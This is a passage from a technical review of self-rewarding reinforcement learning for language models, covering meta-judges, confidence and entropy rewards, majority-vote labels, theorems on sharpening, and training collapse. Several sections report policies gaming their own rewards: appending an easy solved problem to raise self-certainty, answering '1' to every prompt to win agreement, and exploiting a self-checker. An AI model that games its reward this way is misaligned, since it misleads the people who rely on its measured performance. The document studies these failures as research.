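In that loop, any improvement in grading is a side effect of training on answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training on the grading itself. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each one eleven times. For the answer whose grades vary most, the model then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing its written judgments two at a time and choosing the more accurate one. DPO trains the model on the judgments with the best and worst records, as well as on the usual pairs of answers. To keep answers from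 getting longer, each pair of answers uses the shortest high-scoring answer as the preferred one and the longest low-scoring answer as the rejected one.

Over four rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the preference for long answers, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The original method with the same safeguard against long answers reached 35.5%, so training the judge seems to add about four points. In the first round, self-judging reached 27.9%, compared with 24.6% for a separate reward model with 34 billion parameters, though the separate model may have favoured long answers.

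It is less clear whether the judge itself became more accurate. On 170 pairs of answers, the original Llama model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time. Agreement fell to 51.5% after the initial training on human-derived grading examples, then rose to 57.4% by the fourth round. On pairs the model had selected with its own scores, agreement by the end was 64.5% with judge training and 64.4% without it.

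Judge training also strengthened a bias toward high scores. The meta-judge chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time at first, and 98% of the time after one round of training. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The experiment trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

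*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer. Whole-answer grading had helped least on mathematical tasks.

Another change is to replace grades with comparisons, on the theory that saying which of two answers is better is easier than scoring either alone. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERL*, do this without any human-derived grading examples. Their model writes four answers and compares every pair four times, reversing the order in half the comparisons because judges often favour one position. In its basic form, the verdict reward is

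r(x, y; θ) = (comparisons that y wins) / (comparisons that include y)

Each answer takes part in twelve comparisons, so one that wins nine earns 0.75. The full version counts only comparisons between answers of similar length and gives more credit to shorter winners. As a judge, the model also earns +1 for each comparison that agrees with the overall ranking and −1 for each that contradicts it. GRPO trains both roles at once, without a KL penalty.

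With this method, Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, close to the 62.2% of Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size. When Ou and colleagues trained the same model with the original self-rewarding method, without human seed data, it scored 51.3%, slightly below its starting score. Removing the judge's reward from the new method reduced the score to 54.5%.

But that reward measures only consistency, so a judge that always preferred the more flattering answer would receive it in full. The result also doesn't show that self-judging can work without people, because Qwen3-8B's developers had already trained it extensively. And as in the earlier work, another language model judged which answers were better.

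### Confidence as the reward

A model can judge its own answer without writing a verdict. Each time it produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could have produced, and these probabilities show how certain it was. Advocates of confidence rewards point out that models tend to be less certain about unfamiliar questions and more certain when they are right. If so, rewarding certainty should favour sound reasoning.

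Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called **self-certainty** in a method they named Intuitor. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, T the length of the answer and pₜ(v) the probability of token v at position t. The reward is the average divergence of the model's probabilities from the uniform distribution U, which treats every token as equally likely:

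r(x, y; θ) = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σᵥ log[V · pₜ(v)]

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, use negative entropy in a method called RENT:

r(x, y; θ) = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

Pathak, who had earlier worked on curiosity rewards, co-wrote the paper, which describes its reward as reversing the usual aim of exploration methods.

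The two formulas can give different rewards, even though they look interchangeable. The table shows this for a single position in an answer, with a vocabulary of three tokens.

| Probabilities of the three tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | −1.10 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.93 | −0.39 |
| 0.50, 0.499, 0.001 | 1.67 | −0.70 |

Both rewards are lowest when the model gives every token the same probability. Negative entropy is highest in the second row, where nearly all the probability is on one token. Self-certainty is highest in the third row, where two tokens share nearly all the probability and the third has almost none. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends heavily on how small the smallest probabilities are.

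Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, using self-certainty as the reward instead of the known answers. They compared this with a reward for matching the known answers and with a voting reward, and used GRPO for all three. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, while LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O test programming, which was not in the training data.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
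|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Voting | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty improved performance on mathematics about three-quarters as much as rewarding known answers did, and it did better than either alternative on programming. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the reward depends on every token instead of only the final answer. Their models began to explain their reasoning before writing code, which the researchers think made the answers easier for the models themselves to follow.

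The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B gained even more, rising from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but its gain is weaker evidence. The model had been answering chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of the gain probably came from learning to respond in the expected form.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the idea that the judge should change with the policy. When they computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append an easy, already solved problem to each answer, which raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current model computed the reward. Updating the judge is not always enough, since training also collapsed when they optimised self-certainty directly as a loss function, without GRPO's comparison among answers.

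They also reported collapse with an entropy reward, but Prabhudesai and colleagues found that such a reward worked across six models from three families. One of their largest gains was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 11.0% to 27.0%. On MATH500, the same model rose from 76.2% to 82.3%. They also trained models with a reward based only on whether the answer was in the right format. This gave 15.6% on AIME and 77.4% on MATH500, so formatting explains some of the improvement but not most.

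In most of these tests, the model trained on the same questions it was later tested on, but without their answers. Only GSM8K had separate training and test questions, and there the entropy reward beat the format reward for just three of the six models. Most of the six already scored above 74%, which left less room for improvement.

### Agreement as the reward

Taking the most common of many answers is an old way to get better results from a language model. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turn it into a training signal. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. For each question, it writes 64 answers, and the most common final answer a* becomes the label. The voting reward is

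r(x, y; θ) = 1 if y's final answer is a*, and 0 otherwise

The reported gains are large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from a different model family, rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. There were exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's drop from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Zuo and colleagues found that this training can raise a model's accuracy above that of its initial majority vote, which supplies the first labels. On AMC, a set of competition problems, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote. The labels change during training, and as the model improves, its votes improve too. On MATH-500, the 7B model's accuracy during training stayed close to that of the same model trained on the correct answers.

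It is less obvious why the method works on AIME, where only 37% of the initial labels were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit". A wrong answer should receive a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong. The model's wrong answers varied so much that 92% of the rewards were correct at the start.

That percentage overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten samples contain three 4s, one 7 and six other answers that are all different. The label is 4, so the three 4s and the 7 get the wrong reward and the other six answers get the right one, which makes the rewards 60% accurate. But GRPO gives each 4 an advantage of about +1.53 and every other answer, including the 7, an advantage of about −0.65, so only the wrong answer 4 becomes more likely. Whenever the label is wrong, every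 answer with a positive advantage is also wrong, however accurate the rewards are on average. The gains on AIME must therefore come from questions where the vote was right, and what the model learned on those may have corrected votes on other questions.

Some of the improvement may also be in how the model presents its answers. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. On the easiest problems, its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Before training, it had done worse on these problems than on those of medium difficulty, which suggests that difficulty was not the main obstacle and that the model often failed to finish or format its answers. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%, which the researchers attribute to a lack of prior knowledge.

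Later work has focused on when the vote can be trusted. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a majority can reflect a systematic error, especially on complex problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) says the field still lacks a formal account of when self-generated labels are reliable.

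### A theorem about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* gives a mathematical guarantee for repeated self-rewarding in which the reward is an answer's log-probability. In each of T rounds, the model writes n pairs of answers. It then trains on the difference in reward within each pair, with a penalty for moving away from the model at the start of the round.

The theorem bounds how often the final model is insufficiently confident. Call the answer to which a model gives the highest probability its top answer. The model fails on a prompt if its top answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less. If δ is 0.1, for example, the top answer must have a probability above 90%. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the model fails is at most

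(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Three quantities describe the models involved:

- κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its top answer. It is large if the starting model is unsure.
- c is the lowest probability that any top answer has, on any prompt in any round.
- γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the runner-up.

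The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of pairs halves it. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A second theorem shows that a single round can fail badly, because in some cases no single-round algorithm can bring the failure rate below roughly √(κ₀/n). The paper concludes from these results that repetition lets a model overcome a poor start.

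The definitions make that conclusion weaker than it sounds. The minimum c includes the starting model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks with more rounds is therefore never larger than the term that stays, and extra rounds can at best halve the bound. If c is 0.04 and n is 10,000, the expression in square brackets is at most 10 after one round, 6.1 after two and 5.2 after three, and never drops below 5.

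The theorem does not consider whether answers are correct. When δ is 0.1, a model that gives 95% probability to a wrong answer on every prompt counts as a complete success. The theorem guarantees only sharpening, so it supports the case for self-judging only if the model's top answers are already good. It also does not cover verdict rewards, since a model can give a low grade to an answer it was very likely to write.

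A real training run may break several of the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the available models include the exact optimum of the training objective and that each round finds the model with the lowest loss, but actual training stops at an approximation. It also assumes that β shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, whereas Yuan and colleagues kept β at 0.1 as the number of pairs grew. The paper works out a version for a simple class of models but leaves full transformers, the networks behind current language models, to future work.

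Long answers cause the greatest difficulty. An answer can usually be worded in many ways, so the top answer and the runner-up may differ by a single comma, which makes γ tiny. Any exact wording is also very improbable. If a model's top answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole answer's probability is about 7 in 10 billion. With c that small, the bound guarantees nothing unless each round has more than a billion pairs, and the first self-judged round in the work of Yuan and colleagues had 3,964.

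## The case that self-judging only strengthens existing beliefs

In a March 2026 paper, He et al. argue that voting and confidence rewards only make the starting model more confident in the answers it already favours, so any improvement depends on those answers being right. They support this with a theorem about voting and many training runs, mostly on a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

### How voting amplifies the majority answer

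Take a single question, and let p be the share of the model's answers that match the most common one. The average voting reward equals this share. Suppose an update moves that share from p to q. The move with the smallest KL penalty scales all the majority answers by one factor and all the others by another, so the training objective becomes

q − β [ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

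q/(1 − q) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

A full step, meaning one that reaches the best policy for the current rewards, therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), or about 2.72 when β = 1. A 60% majority then grows to 80% after one full step, 92% after two and 97% after three. The formula has no term for correctness, so the majority grows by the same amount whether it is right or wrong. After three steps, accuracy is 97% if the majority answer is right and 3% if the other 40% of answers were the right ones.

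A theorem by He and colleagues extends this to repeated training. If the most common answer never changes and every update covers at least some minimum fraction of a full step, that answer's share converges to 100%. They trained on four problems separately, drawing 1,024 samples at each step. The most common answer went from between 7% and 15% of the samples at the start to more than 98% after 50 steps.

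He and colleagues only sketch a proof for confidence rewards. If the reward is the average log-probability of an answer's L tokens, a full step raises the answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/(βL) and then rescales it. Among answers of equal length, this widens existing differences in probability. The argument requires more probable answers to earn higher rewards, and He and colleagues acknowledge that self-certainty does not meet this condition. Their claim that every confidence reward sharpens the starting model therefore rests partly on experiments.

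### Testing the theorem's assumptions

The derivation measures each KL penalty from the policy at the start of that step, so the penalty never limits the total change. If it instead measured the penalty from the initial model, every step would have the same optimum, and with β = 1 the 60% majority would stop growing at 80%.

A fixed reference makes little difference in practice, because real values of β are far below 1. With *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, e^(1/β) is about 72 billion, so a 60% majority would stop growing only when all the other answers together had about one chance in 100 billion. Training with a KL penalty still collapsed in experiments by He and colleagues. They used no penalty by default, and adding one with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training less steady.

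The assumption that the most common answer never changes is more doubtful, partly because of sampling. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two sources of error in a vote: the model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may fail to reveal which answer is most probable. Drawing more samples reduces only the second. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, a vote among 9 samples picks the right answer 27% of the time, and a vote among 65 samples only about 5% of the time. The larger vote more reliably identifies the answer the model favours, which here is wrong, and the samples alone can't show whether a large majority is right.

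The runs by He and colleagues fit this account. Voting collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per question and within 220 steps with 16. With 8 or fewer, training stayed stable for a full pass through the data.

The other reason is that all questions share the same parameters, so training on one can change the most common answer to another. The theorem treats each question in isolation. If its assumptions held everywhere, final accuracy would equal the share of questions on which the most common answer was right at the start. But Zuo and colleagues found that training can lift a model above that share, and He and colleagues' own appendix confirms it. On a set of competition problems, 1,024 samples per question put the initial share at 37.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 50.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After training with the voting reward, their average accuracy was 48.9% and 68.1%. The larger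 model must therefore have gained correct answers on at least 17% of the questions despite its most common answer to them being wrong at the start. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that voting only amplifies what is already there, at least if the claim is about each question separately.

### Early gains and later collapse

The collapse itself was already known. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a voting reward on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. At first, accuracy on separate tests rose about as fast as in training with known answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the voting reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model responded to every prompt with a few incoherent words and the final answer 1. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent this.

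He and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Early on, voting matched or beat training on known answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising while test accuracy and the share of correct rewards fell. To check whether poor settings caused this, they varied the sampling temperature, the number of answers per question, the KL penalty and the batch size for five rewards.

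These settings strongly affected how soon voting collapsed. With a separate update for each of the 64 questions in a batch, it collapsed within 20 steps, because most updates used answers from an outdated policy. Even with the most stable settings, it collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The five rewards failed in different ways, and their formulas largely explain how:

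- **Voting and self-certainty** declined gradually. Voting looks only at final answers, so it gives the model no direct reason to distort the text before them.
- **The probability of the whole answer** produced very short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35, while a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.00003.
- **Negative entropy and average log-probability** produced repetition. Both rewards average over tokens, and a model is nearly certain of the next word when it is repeating itself. If 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 900 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to 0.06.

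He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable, which goes slightly beyond their results. Self-certainty never collapsed in the tests that varied the number of answers per question, although it did not improve the model much.

Sharpening also cannot explain the collapse by itself. According to the theorem, the model ends up giving each question the answer that was most common at the start. Its accuracy should then level off at that of the initial majority vote, which is usually higher than the model's starting average. The collapsed model instead answers 1 to every question. As Shafayat and colleagues point out, this also earns the maximum reward, because the reward depends only on agreement.

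In an extreme run, He and colleagues held one vote on each of 1,024 questions and then made 1,024 updates without recomputing the votes. The model came to agree with the votes completely, and its accuracy on three separate tests fell to zero. Since the votes never changed and the test questions were not in the training data, the damage must have spread through the shared parameters.

### What happens to individual problems

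Average accuracy cannot show whether training corrects mistakes or only makes the model more consistent. He et al. therefore trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. They tracked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always chooses the most probable next token. After 100 passes, the greedy answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it started with, whether right or wrong.

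The outcome depended on whether the highest-reward sample was usually correct. In the two problems that improved, it was usually correct even though the greedy answer was wrong. Sharpening can therefore correct a mistake when a better answer among the model's samples already has the highest reward.

A test with twenty-five problems, one reward and one small model is narrow. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked how three models performed on individual problems from two mathematics benchmarks during voting training. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. They learned to solve another 0.7%, but their accuracy dropped on 21.6%.

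Most of the damage was in the weakest model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of the problems and learned 0.2% of them. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0.8% and 0.4%. The Llama model's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because of gains on other problems. If accuracy had dropped to zero on every problem that got worse, the average could not have exceeded 46.2%, so the model must have kept some accuracy on many of them, unless the figures come from different points in training.

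Lin and colleagues also found that training sometimes replaced correct majorities with wrong ones, which goes beyond strengthening an initial mistake. On the MATH-500 problems that the Llama model ended up failing, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. Once a wrong answer won the majority, the correct one rarely regained it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with question difficulty.

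### Why confident mistakes do the most damage

A wrong majority earns the voting reward in full, so the most confident mistakes produce the most errors. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, introduce three measures of this problem:

- **Reward noise** is the average difference between the reward an answer received and the reward an answer key would have given it.
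- **Self-feedback bias** measures how closely the reward follows the policy's own judgment. It is 1 minus the average difference between the reward used in training and the reward based on that policy's samples alone. Ordinary voting scores 1, the maximum.
- **Symmetry bias** compares the two kinds of error. It takes the ratio of under-reward to over-reward and subtracts the ratio that would result if errors affected right and wrong answers equally often. A negative value means too much over-reward.

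Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, and a majority vote decides which answers to reward. On the first question, eight answers are right, so the vote makes no errors. On the second, seven answers share the same mistake, two are right and one makes a different mistake, so the vote wrongly rewards seven answers and fails to reward the two right ones. In total, 9 of the 20 rewards are wrong, which gives a reward noise of 0.45. The ratio of under-reward to over-reward is 2/7, or 0.29. Because half of the 20 answers are right, unbiased errors would give a ratio of 1, so the symmetry bias is 0.29 − 1 = −0.71.

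To find out which reward errors matter, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves, so the model could not have memorised them. With ordinary voting, it reached 57.6% accuracy. They then used the answer key to correct some of the rewards during training. Correcting the rewards for all the right answers that had not been rewarded raised final accuracy to 74.8%. Correcting the rewards for only 30% of the wrong answers that had been rewarded raised it slightly more, to 75.4%, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0%.

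That last figure is about as good as the 93.2% from training on known answers. Voting rewards wrong answers only when the majority is wrong, so removing those rewards leaves every answer to that question with a reward of 0, and GRPO makes no update. In effect, the model trained only on questions where its vote was right, and that was enough. However, Tan and colleagues needed the answer key to know which votes to ignore.

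The same arithmetic test gives the clearest evidence of sharpening. The table compares average accuracy with the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Known answers | 93.2% | 95.5% |
| Voting | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Self-certainty | 60.4% | 61.5% |
| Verdict | 48.3% | 70.6% |
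| Tan and colleagues' ensemble of four | 71.5% | 75.8% |

The starting model could solve most of the problems, but not consistently. Training with voting raised its average accuracy, but the model lost the ability to solve almost a third of the problems. Its average accuracy was then almost equal to the share of problems it could solve at all, so it was giving the same answer to each problem nearly every time. Training with known answers raised both figures.

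Tan and colleagues' remedy makes the reward depend less on any one policy. They train several copies of a model on different questions and pool their answers to compute the rewards. When the pooled vote is uncertain, minority answers receive partial credit and the majority answer counts for less in the update. At the end, they merge the copies into one model.

Pooling across two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 25.7% to 37.5%. The best earlier self-judging method reached 35.3%, and training with known answers reached 38.9%. The reported 6.2% improvement over earlier methods is relative and equals 2.2 percentage points. On the arithmetic problems, pooling gained more over the earlier methods but remained over 20 points behind training with known answers. Pooling reduces the errors particular to one copy, but all the copies start from the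 same model and may share its mistakes.

### Learning from wrong answers

The best reply from defenders of self-judging comes from another of He and colleagues' experiments. They used a voting reward to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 DAPO problems, selected because the model's majority answer was wrong and more than 40% of its samples agreed on it. In a few early steps, one or two of the votes happened to be right, but after 100 steps, all of them were wrong. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which were not part of this training.

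Sharpening can account for this if it carries over from one problem to another. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a test question half the time and spreads its other attempts over many wrong ones. Making the model more decisive will tend to raise its accuracy on that question, even if the training problems reinforced only mistakes. He and colleagues tested this by training on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward sample was usually wrong. Each time, two other problems changed from wrong to right. But these were the same two that had improved in the single-problem runs, so the researchers had chosen test cases that were already likely to change.

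Shared parameters may also spread real improvements. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained a model on problems half of which had wrong labels. Early in training, accuracy rose about equally on the correctly and incorrectly labelled problems, and a gap opened only later. They prove that this can happen when updates from correct labels also help on the other problems.

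However, their theorem does not cover the 32-problem experiment. It requires enough correct labels and assumes that the right answer starts out more probable than the wrong label. A wrong majority violates that assumption by definition. Yang and colleagues also note that a wrong label does direct harm only if the model can produce it, since otherwise no answer earns the reward. A label chosen by vote always meets this condition, because the model has just produced it.

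A less encouraging explanation is that some models may have memorized the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, rewarded models for matching wrong majority answers. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. They also gave models the first 60% of each benchmark problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also completed 42% of the AMC problems and 20% of the AIME 2024 problems, but none from AIME 2025 or a newer benchmark. If a model has already seen the test problems, almost any training that makes it more decisive may help it recall the answers.

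To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems. On these problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

He and colleagues used a newer and smaller Qwen model, so these results do not automatically apply to it. But *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B. The improvements after training on wrong majorities were also on AIME 2024 and AMC, where the older Qwen model had shown such signs.

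Even random rewards can raise scores on these benchmarks. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Besides memory, one possible cause is GRPO's clipping rule, which limits changes to a token's probability in proportion to its current value. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random rewards might therefore favour what was already likely. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to matter and attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help.

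If random rewards can produce much of the gain, an improvement after training on wrong votes does not show that the model learned anything from the votes. The improvement also depended on using few problems, since He and colleagues' runs on 512 or more collapsed. The result does show that a wrong vote on one problem need not lower accuracy on others. To show that models learn new mathematics this way, researchers would need to repeat the experiment on problems written after the model was trained, preferably with a Llama model as well.

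## Whether new information enters the loop

A curious agent collects observations from its environment, while a language model that judges itself may receive only its own text. Their reward formulas show this difference.

### Rewards that shrink and rewards that grow

Suppose the environment produces each outcome s′ with probability q(s′), and the agent's world model gives it the probability p(s′). The average prediction-error reward is

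E[−log p(s′)] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the environment's own randomness, and the second is the world model's remaining error, which shrinks as the model learns.

A confidence reward involves only one set of probabilities. If the reward is the log-probability of an answer y that the model wrote itself, its average is

E[log π(y)] = −H(π)

This formula uses nothing from outside the model. The reward rises as the model becomes more certain and reaches its maximum of zero when the model always gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

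Suppose a lever opens a door 90% of the time and the world model initially predicts 50%. The average reward for pulling the lever falls from 0.69 to 0.33 as the prediction approaches 90%. A language model split 60–40 between two answers has an average confidence reward of −0.67, which rises to −0.33 at 90–10 and −0.06 at 99–1.

A curiosity reward limits itself because the policy looks for the world model's errors, and the world model then trains on what the policy finds, which removes those errors. In a confidence or voting method, the same parameters produce both the answers and the rewards, so an update that makes the favoured answer more likely also raises the average reward. As the 60% majority grew to 97% in three steps, the average reward rose at each step.

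A language model can't simply use the curious agent's reward. In the standard setup of Yang and colleagues, a world model could predict the next state perfectly by appending the chosen token to the text, so its prediction error, and therefore the reward, would always be zero.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Learning does not reduce H(q), the randomness of the outcomes themselves, so an agent keeps being rewarded for watching the noisy television of Burda and colleagues. A reward based on a model's own verdict does not always rise with its confidence, because the model may be almost certain to write an answer and still reject it when checking. Voting rewards also eventually stop changing the model, since GRPO relies on differences in reward between samples, and there are none once all the samples agree. But the samples can agree on any answer, right or wrong, whereas prediction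 error in a predictable environment reaches zero only when the predictions are right.

### Five commitments for a curious agent

In November 2026, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argued that researchers have borrowed the vocabulary of curiosity without the mechanism. Schmidhuber is a co-author. Their complaint is that current language-model agents vary how they sample from a fixed model, or what text they feed into it, without improving a model of the environment. They reserve the word "curious" for systems that meet four commitments:

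- **Predict the environment.** The agent predicts how the environment will respond to its actions. Predictions about its own output do not count.
- **Update from interaction.** Those predictions improve during an episode because of what the agent observes in it.
- **Act to learn.** The agent chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
- **Retain the improvement.** What it learned stays available after the original observations have left its context, the text the model can read at one time.

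A fifth commitment, choosing what to investigate, applies to open-ended research where nobody supplies the question.

They illustrate the difference with two agents studying a new material. One generates varied hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The other keeps several competing hypotheses, predicts the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, and runs the most informative experiment. Both agents interact with the material, but only the second meets the commitments.

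Amayuelas and colleagues single out two methods that offer a "curiosity" bonus computed from the model's own text. In one of them, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, train a model on known answers and add a bonus for answers that the model itself found improbable:

B = −(1/T) Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Like a curiosity reward, this bonus encourages surprise, but the surprise comes from the model's own output rather than from new observations. The bonus for any particular answer falls as that answer becomes more likely, while the average bonus reflects the policy's entropy, which is highest when the model writes at random. Observations don't reduce that average, so the designers have to. Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a fraction of the main reward and reduce its weight during training. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 48.2% on four mathematics benchmarks both without the bonus and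 with a constant bonus weight. It averaged 50.6% when the weight dropped abruptly after an early phase of strong exploration.

The criticism applies less well to a second bonus in the same paper. Several predictors estimate the reward that a partly written answer will earn, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their estimates. The known answers determine the correct estimates, so this deviation shrinks as the predictors train on more data, without a schedule to reduce it. Amayuelas and colleagues discuss only the perplexity bonus. Outside information also enters *CDE* through its main reward, and the bonuses affect which answers the model tries.

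The other method, CoVo, is a clearer case because it uses no known answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) divides each solution into steps and measures how probable the model finds each sampled final answer at each step. A solution gets a higher reward if most of its steps already favour its own final answer, and if any step that favours a different one comes early. In a five-step solution where only the second step favours another answer, the consistency score is 4/5 and the volatility score is 1/5.

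Zhang and colleagues worried that training would make the model's solutions too similar to compare, so CoVo rewards the model both for agreeing with itself and for taking steps to which it assigns low probability. With CoVo, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 47.0% to 51.2% on MATH-500, close to the 51.8% it reached with GRPO and known answers. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that such methods are useful, for example for broadening a search, but they deny that the model learns anything about an environment.

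Amayuelas and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that a language model's predictions already improve as observations accumulate in its context. They grant that this may meet the first two commitments, but reply that the agent still chooses its actions for the task reward and loses the improvement when the text leaves its context. The second is that agents with tools interact with real environments. They reply that interaction is not enough, citing a study by Engländer and colleagues in which agents discovered useful information and then failed to act on it. The third is that reinforcement learning changes the weights. They reply that these changes usually come between episodes, too late to guide what the agent does next.

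These replies defend a definition better than they explain where information comes from. An observation is new information even if the agent later loses it, and a weight update made the next day can still incorporate what the environment did. The first commitment matters most for judging a training reward, because it concerns whether anything beyond the model's own output affects the reward.

### A model that checks its own arithmetic

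The best evidence that a model can improve without such an input comes from He and colleagues, who otherwise criticize self-judging. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 problems from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 7 and a target of 34, one solution is 4 × 7 + 6. Finding it takes some search, but it is easy to see that 4 × 6 + 7 is wrong because it equals 31. The model wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and that yes or no answer became the reward.

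Both models reached higher accuracy on 1,000 separate problems than they did when the reward was average log-probability. Around step 200, the share of correct rewards fell, which He and colleagues interpret as the policy trying to exploit the checker. It then recovered and settled above 50%. The number of solutions that were actually correct rose throughout.

The recovery could have happened without the model becoming a better checker. Suppose it always accepts 90% of right solutions and 70% of wrong ones. Then 48% of its verdicts are correct when 30% of its solutions are right, and 66% are correct when 60% are right. This lenient checker gives right solutions a higher average reward than wrong ones, so training on its verdicts can still make right solutions more common.

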